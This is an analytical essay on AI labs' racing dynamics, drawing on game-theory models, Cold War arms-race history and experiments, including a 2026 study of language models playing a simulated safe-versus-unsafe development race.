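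OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its "Superalignment" team, which was to work on controlling much more capable AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite press reports that it had not kept the promise. If so, a rival that relied on the promise would have overestimated OpenAI's investment in safety. Secrecy can therefore protect misplaced trust as well as misplaced distrust, and labs' secrecy alone doesn't show which is more common.

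### Planning for the worst

A cautious planner may ignore probabilities and compare the worst that could happen under each choice. With the payoffs above, the worst result of restraint is 0 and the worst result of racing is 2, so the planner races. Such a planner races in every assurance game, because racing together is always better than restraining alone (P > S). The planner would race even if mutual restraint were worth 4,000 instead of 4. With the original payoffs, the planner would also race when 99% sure of the rival's restraint, although restraint would then bring an expected 3.96 and racing only 2.99.

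Since P is also greater than S in a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that plans for the worst case races in both games. Its leaders may know they are in an assurance game and still race. Evidence that a rival will hold back doesn't change their decision unless it makes them certain.

American officials faced a version of this choice when they debated whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters said that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain".

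Similar arguments are common in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for racing relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough for its owner to dominate the world. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecast of AI's next decade has reportedly been influential in US policy circles, as writing in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". They also quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance in AI the single greatest risk the technology poses. Someone who believes this can weigh probabilities in the ordinary way and still reach almost the same result as a worst-case planner. If restraining alone is worth −100 instead of 0, the trust threshold rises from 67% to 99%.

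Worst-case planning favours racing only if the planner assumes the worst about rivals but not about the technology. Suppose a lab also assumed the worst about its own models, and so treated catastrophe as certain if anyone built superintelligent AI. In the previous section's model, with a prize W and a catastrophe D, racing would then bring −D whatever the rival did. Restraint would bring −D if the rival raced and 0 if it didn't, so it would never be worse than racing and might be better.

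Aschenbrenner and Andreessen Horowitz were writing about countries, in a public debate. Their statements show that worst-case reasoning is common in arguments for racing, but they are weaker evidence of how labs plan than a lab's own decision about when to train its next model. A lab could repeat such arguments in public and plan differently in private.

### How a few committed racers can set everyone racing

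A lab can also end up racing because of what it thinks other labs fear. In a simple example, labs fall into ten equally common groups according to how readily they race. Labs in group 1 always race. Labs in the other nine groups all prefer mutual restraint, but a lab in group 2 races if it thinks its rival is at least 10% likely to race. This threshold rises by 10 percentage points with each group, reaching 90% for group 10. Two labs have to choose at the same time, without knowing each other's group.

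Group 1 will certainly race, so every lab faces at least a 10% chance that its rival will. That is enough to make group 2 race, which raises the chance to 20%. Group 3 then races, which raises it to 30%. This continues until group 10 faces a 90% chance and races too, so every lab ends up racing even though nine in ten prefer mutual restraint.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that this can happen however rare the committed racers are, as long as the other labs differ enough in how much they dislike racing. In their model, each player knows its own cost of arming, c, but not the other's. A player that doesn't arm while the other does loses d, which is more than any player's cost of arming. There is also a small gain from arming alone, and players whose cost is below that gain are the committed racers. Leaving this small gain aside, a player arms if the chance that the other will arm, multiplied by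 d, is at least c. Let F(c) be the share of players whose cost is c or less. If

F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost c, then each player has reason to arm once it expects everyone with a lower cost to do so. The only equilibrium is then an arms race. In the ten-group example, the costs run from 0 to 90% of d in equal steps, and the condition holds at every step.

A small gap between thresholds can break the chain. Suppose group 4 races only if it sees at least a 35% chance, rather than 30%, that its rival will race. Groups 1 to 3 still race, but that brings the chance only to 30%, so the other seven groups can hold back. The chain also depends on each side being unsure of the other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if everyone knew one player's preferences, and committed racers were rare, restraint could again be stable.

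In the chain of doubts that Acharya and Ramsay describe, each side has its own noisy reading of the same situation. In this model, one player's reluctance to arm can be unrelated to the other's, because it depends on things like their politics, their morals and what else they could do with the money. Either kind of doubt can start a race on its own. In Kydd's 1997 model, however, players either are greedy or want only security, with nothing in between. No chain can form there, because a player that wants only security has no reason to arm if greedy players are rare enough.

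It isn't obvious which of these models suits AI labs better. There are only a few frontier labs and their leaders know one another, so they may have a fair idea of how reluctant each rival is to race. If they don't, a lab could expect all its rivals to race without thinking that any particular one is committed to racing.

### When cheap talk helps

The labs in the ten-group example might try talking to each other first. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it freely and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk looks useless here, because every lab wants its rival to show restraint, whatever it plans to do itself. Every lab would therefore say it is peaceful, so nobody would learn anything from the claim.

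Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. Before choosing whether to arm, each player sends one of two messages, "dove" or "hawk". The most reluctant players say "dove" and mean it. The most aggressive also say "dove", because they hope to arm while the other side doesn't. Players in between, who would arm on a slight suspicion, say "hawk" because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. If both say "hawk", both hold back, because each has learned that the other is not a committed racer. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the reluctant players hold back and take the small risk that they are facing an aggressive one.

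In the ten-group example, group 2 says "hawk" and everyone else says "dove". One of the nine groups that say "dove" is made up of committed racers, so a lab that hears "dove" has a one in nine chance, or about 11%, of facing one. That is below the 20% at which group 3 would race, so groups 3 to 10 all restrain when both labs say "dove". Talk raises the chance that both labs restrain from zero to 65%, assuming that the gain from racing alone is close to zero. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model falls almost to zero.

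Talk works by separating the jumpy players from the peaceful ones, which it can do even though committed racers lie. An AI lab would reveal more by admitting that it would race at the first sign of trouble than by offering to slow down if the others do, because a committed racer could make the same offer but has no reason to make that admission. But there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. And if most labs had prisoner's dilemma payoffs, talk would not help.

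### Talk of a race

Public statements about AI often undermine trust. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of talented researchers and countries such as China announced plans to lead the world in AI. They also explored how researchers could respond and how people might describe AI development to encourage collaboration.

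Race talk can change what labs expect of one another. If one of Jervis's hunters says he suspects that another will desert, the others have reason to think that he will desert himself. That makes them more likely to desert, which gives him more reason to do so. Similarly, a lab leader who says that rivals will never slow down gives those rivals reason to think that his own lab won't either.

A modest shift in expectations may be enough to make every lab race. In the version of the ten-group example where group 4 races only if the expected share of racers reaches 35%, the chain stops at 30%. Suppose race talk leads everyone to believe that committed racers make up 20% of labs instead of 10%, with the other groups shrinking equally. Groups 1 to 3 now account for about 38% of labs, so group 4 races, and every later group follows. The chance that a lab races rises from 30% to 100%, although nobody's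 preferences have changed.

Talk also affects how labs interpret a rival's speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a developer is racing if it acts mainly to reach AGI before others do. From outside, a lab that moves quickly to please its customers looks much like one that moves quickly to beat its rivals. If the lab's chief executive talks about winning, rivals are likely to assume it is trying to beat them. In laboratory experiments, even the name of a game can affect whether people cooperate in it.

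Recruitment may lead to the same result more slowly. A lab that presents its work as a race is likely to attract people who want to win one, and people who would rather slow down may go elsewhere. The lab may then start to prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. A belief about the lab that was mistaken when it had assurance payoffs would now be true, so correcting beliefs would no longer help. The scarcity of researchers, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out, gives labs a motive to talk about a race if ambitious recruits respond to such talk, but it doesn't show that they do.

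The effect of race talk on policy is easier to see. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that restrictions such as those on using copyrighted material would hurt the United States in a race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to "race to" AGI. The U.S. government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. If such arguments keep rules weak, racing stays more profitable than it would be under stricter ones. They may also make restraint harder, since a lab that slows down can look as if it is letting its country down.

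Lab leaders have added to the race talk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Amodei as saying that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026", Altman as saying that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Hassabis as putting human-level AI three to five years away. Such short forecasts weaken the case for patient reassurance, which is worthwhile only if there are later rounds in which to use the trust it builds. Altman and Amodei have also said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

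These statements are evidence of race talk, but they are weaker evidence on whether labs misjudge each other. Altman and Amodei had China in mind as the rival, and a lab leader could believe that China will race regardless while expecting other American labs to hold back if they felt safe. That leader might still find it hard to slow down, because an agreement among American labs would not include China. The forecasts may also have been sincere, and a leader who expects AGI soon can hardly avoid making others feel that time is short.

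### When distrust is the safer mistake

A lab might answer that it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting. In the 1930s, British leaders worried about repeating what they saw as the mistakes that led to the First World War. Jervis says this worry made them too ready to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet. Baliga and Sjöström use the agreement to illustrate how Hitler acted as an insincere dove, since he signed treaties he did not intend to keep. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was better armed than they were.

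The trust threshold already accounts for the danger of misplaced trust. It is two thirds rather than one half in the running example because a lab loses 2 if it trusts a rival that races, but only 1 if it distrusts a rival that would have restrained. A lab that also lowers its estimate of the rival's restraint out of caution counts the same danger twice. If it thinks its rival is 75% likely to restrain but plans on 60%, it will race for an expected payoff of 2.75, when restraint would have given it an expected 3.

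Distrust also does more harm if the labs will meet again, because racing now gives up the benefits of trust later. In the two-round example, the threshold fell from 67% to 40% for this reason. Leaders who think of extra weapons as a way to "play it safe", in Jervis's phrase, consider the money they spend but overlook that the other side will arm in response, leaving them less secure.

How much suspicion is reasonable depends largely on how much a lab would suffer if a rival took advantage of it. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence, while a vulnerable state must act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because the sea protected it, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. A well-funded lab with loyal customers could probably survive delaying a release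 by a month even if its rivals didn't follow. A lab that needs its next model to raise money might not, so its suspicion would be reasonable even if all its rivals would gladly slow down.

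## Evidence from the Cold War: surveys and archives

Hardly anyone has asked the decision-makers in an arms race what they want and what they think the other side wants. The psychologist Scott Plous did so in the 1980s, when game theorists usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union might instead be in a perceptual dilemma, in which each misjudged what the other wanted.

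### What Plous measured

Plous surveyed the US Senate and people who stood in for Soviet political elites. He also reviewed American and Soviet political declarations.

Game theorists normally assume that both players see the same table of payoffs. Plous concluded that the superpowers saw two different tables, and that neither table gave the true value of the outcomes. Each side's favourite outcome depended on who was describing it:

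| | What the United States wants most | What the Soviet Union wants most |
|---|---|---|
| According to American leaders | Both reduce their arms | Only the Soviet Union arms |
| According to Soviet leaders | Only the United States arms | Both reduce their arms |
| In fact, if this is a perceptual dilemma | Both reduce their arms | Both reduce their arms |

In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) set out three conditions for a perceptual dilemma. Each side most prefers mutual arms reductions, least prefers disarming while the other arms, and believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. In the notation of the two games, each side's highest payoff is R and its lowest is S, but it believes the other side's highest payoff is T.

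Suppose both sides have the assurance payoffs from the earlier examples (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), but each thinks the other has T = 4 and R = 3. Each is certain the other will arm, so it arms too and gets 2 instead of 0, though both would have got 4 if neither had armed. Each side then takes the other's new missiles as proof that it was right about the other's payoffs.

A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much a senator trusted the Soviet Union. A senator could think that Soviet leaders most wanted to arm alone and still expect them to settle for mutual cuts, because weapons are expensive or because the United States would retaliate. A survey of preferences also can't show that a better-informed senator would have voted for a smaller arsenal.

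### Whose description to believe

Plous had two descriptions of what each country wanted, its own and its rival's. The arms race was a perceptual dilemma only if each country described itself accurately. If each country instead described its rival accurately, then each side wanted to be the only one armed, and the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders tended to believe the unflattering descriptions. Australian researchers followed up Plous's work by surveying federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups. Respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma between the superpowers more often than a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed, but respondents often thought that both countries were aggressive and that nuclear war was not unlikely.

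These Australians had less reason than an American senator to flatter the United States, which counts in favour of their view. But they had also watched both superpowers arm for decades, and an arms race looks much the same from outside whether it is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Plous later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders preferred, and used their answers in his case for the perceptual dilemma. All these surveys measured what outsiders thought the superpowers wanted, so they are at best indirect evidence of the superpowers' actual preferences.

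The senators' own answers are more direct evidence, but a serious objection is that they may not have been candid. An elected politician would find it awkward to write that the best outcome is for America to be armed and its rival defenceless, but could attribute the same wish to the Soviet Union in 1985 without political risk. Two countries that each secretly wanted to arm alone could therefore have produced the pattern that Plous took as evidence of a perceptual dilemma.

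Surveys of politicians can also mislead because of who replies. Suppose 60 of the 100 senators would most like their country to arm alone, and the other 40 would most like mutual disarmament. If half of the 40 return the questionnaire but only one in ten of the 60 do, mutual disarmament comes first in 20 of the 26 replies, or 77%, even though only 40% of senators prefer it.

The Soviet half of the evidence is weaker still. Surrogates who say what Soviet leaders want are guessing at someone else's preferences, and people's ability to do that is what was in doubt. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, by Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, raises a related problem with experiments that use university students to study political decisions. It argues that highly experienced leaders are more likely to behave like the rational decision-makers of theory,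 so results from other people may not apply to them. Public declarations don't show what Soviet leaders wanted either, because a government that wanted to arm alone would also have claimed to want peace.

Even accurate answers from senators would not establish what the United States would do. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority, so 60 senators who sincerely wanted mutual reductions could still have failed to get them. A survey of AI researchers would have the same weakness if their chief executives and investors wanted something else.

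### Preferences that changed during the Cold War

In his 1993 article, Plous held that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that a perceptual dilemma had become the better model only later. If he was right, American leaders who thought in 1950 that the Soviet Union wanted to arm while the United States disarmed were right, but leaders who still thought so in the late 1980s were mistaken.

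The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb fits the earlier period. US leaders believed that if the Soviet Union had developed the bomb first, it would have tested the weapon and tried to exploit its lead. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who studied the prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, thought the leaders were "probably right".

A belief about a rival's preferences can therefore become wrong because nobody revises it. An AI lab might have been right a few years ago to think that a rival preferred racing alone to mutual restraint. If the rival has since come to see the technology as more dangerous, its preferences may have changed without its competitors noticing.

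Mikhail Gorbachev's early years as Soviet leader, as described in the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, show how slowly such beliefs can change. He suspended underground nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987 and let American scientists put seismic equipment near the Soviet test sites. In 1987 he agreed to a treaty that required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States, and he let Americans visit an unfinished radar station that would probably have violated an earlier treaty. In December 1988 he promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks without asking for anything in return.

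European and American audiences had generally met Gorbachev's calls for disarmament with cynicism, according to a declassified American paper in the Reagan Library written after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. He had complained openly that nobody took his proposals seriously. The paper described his latest efforts as a search for "a more serious image" on arms control, a description that could fit either a sincere leader or a skilful propagandist.

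Plous recommended a clear series of disarmament initiatives with a time limit as the way out of a perceptual dilemma. The time limit caps what a country can lose if its rival takes advantage. Gorbachev's test moratorium was similar, and agreements followed, but this doesn't prove that the Soviet Union had wanted mutual reductions all along. George Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, which would mean that American pressure forced the Soviet Union to give way. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had overawed them, though they would have had reason to deny it even if it were true.

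Robert Jervis, who did more than anyone to develop the spiral model, never settled whether each side's search for security had driven the Cold War. In *Psychology and Security* he wrote that he had given different answers over the years.

### The German atomic bomb

Historians, unlike survey researchers, can compare what one side feared with what the other side was doing. Kahneman and Renshon recommend this kind of check in *Hawkish Biases*. They expect leaders to interpret an opponent's intentions too negatively, because psychologists have found such biases in experiments. But those experiments did not involve conflict, so Kahneman and Renshon treat the bias as a hypothesis to test against evidence of what leaders believed at the time.

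*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two occasions when scientists helped start a race against a rival that was not racing. Belfield wrote it as a warning to people who might one day support a crash programme to build AGI.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt urging an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and many physicists who had fled Europe feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. The resulting Manhattan Project took up 0.4% of the country's GDP in its peak year.

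Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, also could not rule out that a nuclear reaction would ignite the atmosphere.

Roosevelt's decision came eight months before the German one, so the fear was reasonable when he acted on it. Belfield himself says the scientists were arguably right to support the project given what they knew. Their mistake came later, when they kept believing in a German crash programme that did not exist.

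The Allies were wrong about what Germany was doing, but there is no sign that they were wrong about what Hitler wanted, so this was not a perceptual dilemma. He gave up the bomb because it was impractical, not because he preferred a world in which nobody had one. An accurate account of his nuclear programme would have reassured the Allies, though knowing his preferences would have frightened them more. Similarly, an AI lab might think a rival is racing when the rival is short of chips, yet still be right that the rival would race if it could.

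### The missile gap

The missile gap comes closer to what Plous had in mind. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November the Gaither Report, a study for the US government, warned of a "missile gap". The US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred such missiles by 1960 or 1961. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to strike back.

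In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at a single site. The United States had about forty.

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND during the missile scare, began to doubt that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, because it had not tried to gain the ability to disarm the United States in a single strike. It could have built many more missiles in the years since its first test, and those years were its only chance to gain that ability.

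His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A government that wanted to dominate the world might also put off building missiles because its first design was poor or a better one was coming. Still, someone who had been sure that the Soviet Union would seize any advantage should have become less sure, since it had passed up a large one.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", presumably to hide his weakness from the United States. So the Soviet Union was trying to look as if it was racing while it was holding back. An AI company that is short of money has a similar reason to exaggerate its progress, and its rivals may believe it.

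Correcting the mistake also caused trouble. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, the American official Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech that let the Soviet Union know the United States no longer believed in the missile gap. The Americans were reassured to find that they were ten times stronger, but the Soviet Union now learned that its rival knew of this advantage. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders took the speech as President Kennedy's reply and as a deliberate humiliation, and it may have helped to bring about the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

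The United States had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. Between 1954 and 1957 its intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers, which couldn't reach the continental United States. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, wrote in *A perilous sense of security* that fear, combined with great technical and economic strength, had made his country "a leading force in the arms race".

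### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Trust can also be misplaced. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and his administration destroyed its stocks and closed the programme. In 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

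People who distrust arms control can cite this as a clear case of a rival exploiting restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argued more generally in August 2026 that hostile political goals drive America's adversaries to arm, and that they use arms control to gain advantages over the United States. If so, better information about American intentions would not have stopped the Soviet programme.

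Belfield interprets the same events as misplaced fear. He says the Soviet Union broke the convention at least partly because it thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed the Americans would cheat. If so, the Soviet Union misjudged an opponent that had disarmed. If the United States trusted the Soviet Union to keep its word, it made the opposite mistake.

Belfield adds a third explanation in a reply to a reader. The Soviet programme had created a large group of officials, soldiers and scientists who had a stake in its growth and influenced how the leadership saw the threat. All three explanations could be true, so it is hard to say how much reassurance would have achieved. But if fear did play a part, the case gives little reason to hope that one side can correct a rival's belief by holding back. Nixon's decision was public, unilateral and real, and the Soviet Union apparently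 still expected cheating.

The United States could be wrong about this without serious harm because it still had its nuclear weapons, so restraining alone was not much worse for it than racing together. If S in the running example were 1.8 instead of 0, the trust threshold would fall from 67% to 17%, and a country could reasonably disarm while expecting its rival to cheat. The American decision is therefore weak evidence that a country, or a lab, would restrain when the stakes were higher.

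### What happened when people learned the truth

The hypothesis about AI labs requires both that labs hold a mistaken belief and that they would slow down once they learned the truth. The Cold War record offers little support for the second claim. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and he resigned. He was the only scientist who did, although according to a reader of Belfield's essay, the others at the Los Alamos laboratory had access to the same information. Officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to stop him from revealing his reasons.

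The United States also did not slow its missile programme after the 1961 estimate. Belfield agrees with his reader that stopping a crash programme is probably harder than never starting one. By the time people learn the truth, a programme has staff, budgets and supporters, and may have new purposes. For instance, the United States was still at war with Japan when the German threat disappeared, so a scientist could keep working on the atomic bomb without believing that Germany was building one. This suggests that correcting a lab's belief would do more good before it has paid for its data centres than after.

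These cases can't show how often countries overestimate their rivals. One reader objected that both of Belfield's main cases supported his warning. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and that it did not establish how representative the cases were. He also mentions times when countries underestimated their rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the war, with much help from spies.

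### How companies differ from superpowers

Each superpower had only one other superpower to misjudge, but each of five AI labs has four rivals, so there are twenty beliefs that could be wrong. A lab could judge three rivals correctly and still race because it is wrong about the fourth. A questionnaire like Plous's would need to ask about each rival by name, because an executive asked about "competitors" may be thinking of the most aggressive one.

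However, AI labs can learn about one another far more easily than the superpowers could. Plous needed surrogates for Soviet elites, while a lab can hire people who worked for a rival last month. A former employee may know whether the rival's leaders take safety seriously in private. A false belief should therefore be less likely to last as long as belief in the missile gap did, although people who have left a company may judge it harshly, and few of them will have heard its chief executive's private views. Former employees may also bring technical knowledge that helps the lab catch up with its rival.

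Companies also sell what they build. A missile in a silo earns nothing, so a country that learns it is far ahead could save money by building fewer. A lab that learns the same thing still has customers who want a better model, so it may keep going. Sales also make a lab's progress more visible, because anyone can test a released model, whereas intelligence agencies had to look for missiles from a distance. Labs are therefore less likely to be badly wrong about each other's products than about unreleased models or what a rival would do if the others slowed down.

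Finally, companies have no armies. American planners feared that a Soviet lead in missiles would allow a surprise attack that left them unable to respond. A lab that falls behind may lose customers, staff and investors, but it can usually try again with its next model. If its leaders see the danger this way, they need less trust in their rivals to hold back than a nuclear power did. But they may be as afraid of falling behind as the planners were if they think the first company to build superintelligent AI will control everything afterwards.

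## Evidence from controlled experiments

Experimenters can set the payoffs and change one thing at a time, whereas historians can't rerun the missile gap to see whether better-informed leaders would have built fewer missiles. But an experiment tests the hypothesis about the labs only if its players would do best by all holding back, and the experiment that looks most like an AI race doesn't quite meet that condition.

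### An AI race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report that experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Both players chose at the same time and then saw each other's choices. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

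Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if only one chose Unsafe, 2.4 for that player and 0.6 for the other. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser kept their earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback.

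Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A player's willingness to take gambles, which they measured beforehand, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

They added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups differed in nationality as well as risk level. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the risk level has no significant effect.

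The main findings are therefore patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han noticed when exploring the data afterwards. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 2.4, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45% of the time would do so about 66% of the time. The link is weaker in the regression they had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, if a player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. This estimate may understate how much players influenced each other, since copying in the first few rounds could have made some pairs more unsafe than others.

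The odds of choosing Unsafe later were about a third higher for people who had opened with it, though this link weakens when the regressions control for the opponent's moves and the state of the race.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is the most fragile. If both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect is barely significant when the regression includes the player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those who were ahead chose Unsafe more. This may be partly mechanical, because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

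### Which game the players were in

In a single round, a player earned more by choosing Unsafe whatever the other player did, and two players who both chose Unsafe earned more than two who both chose Safe. Game theorists call this payoff ranking (T > P > R > S) Deadlock. It gives players even less reason to cooperate than a prisoner's dilemma does, because they have no reason to regret both choosing Unsafe.

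The risk of a setback changes the ranking over a whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han work out what each player could expect if both had to pick Safe or Unsafe at the start and stick to it:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe (R) | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Unsafe (P) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | T > P > R > S |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | R > T > P > S |
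| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | R > T > P > S |

At risks of 60% and 90%, these are the payoffs of an assurance game. The trust threshold is about 68% when the risk is 60%, and only 3% when it is 90%. If the players had faced this choice, all the Unsafe play in the 90% group would look like needless distrust.

But players could switch from round to round, which brings back the temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe just once wins the race by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99 points. So even a player who is certain that the other will always choose Safe does better by choosing Unsafe once, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of retaliation can deter this. Among the four simple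 strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, starting with Safe and then copying the opponent's last move is stable at a maximum risk of 90%, but not at 60%.

So the experiment is some evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, and weaker evidence that they do so because they fear falling behind. It doesn't show that they mistook an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who fully understood the game and trusted the other player could still choose Unsafe. In a survey afterwards, participants said whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. Their answers might have helped to separate distrust from temptation, but the regressions don't include them.

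The game also leaves out the main reason for an AI lab to prefer mutual restraint. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and the other player lost nothing from it. In the earlier model with a prize W and a catastrophe D, a rival's reckless victory could ruin both labs, so a lab might prefer that nobody race.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI language models in the same race, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT and Gemini. Each model played against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human figure of 56%.

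A model can match the human average without playing like people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while nearly all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's races fell into the same two. The opponent's last move best predicted what people did next, whereas the gap between the companies best predicted what GPT-5-nano did.

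It's hard to see which of these models could stand in for a chief executive, and the instructions affect their decisions more than the choice of model does. Pham and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the executive across six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make simulated executives race or hold back by rewriting a sentence in the prompt.

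The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its errors show that sensible-looking moves don't prove a model understands the game. They don't show that the strongest models were confused, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is much smaller and older than Claude Opus 5.

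One of their results bears on the human experiment. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), roughly as expected if falling behind leads players to take risks. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurred because companies that chose Unsafe more often moved into the lead. An experimenter would have to put some players behind at random to find out whether falling behind causes risk-taking.

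### Opening with unconditional cooperation

In an experiment published in 1987, Plous tried to create the mistake in the laboratory. Some people played a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma, in which the two sides see the value of the outcomes differently. Their opponents followed one of two strategies, which Plous called Status Quo and Disarmament Initiatives. Status Quo matched the player's behaviour throughout. Disarmament Initiatives cooperated at first whatever the player did, then switched to matching.

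A strategy of only matching the opponent's moves kept people's behavior, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. Opening with unconditional cooperation worked significantly better in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the theory predicts. A player who would most like to be the only one armed sees a cooperative opponent as an opportunity, while a player who wants mutual restraint but doubts the other side learns that the other side may want it too.

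The experiment suggests why a lab's offer to slow down if everyone else does may achieve little. A lab that only matches its rivals will race for as long as they do, so until they slow down, it behaves just like a lab that would race regardless.

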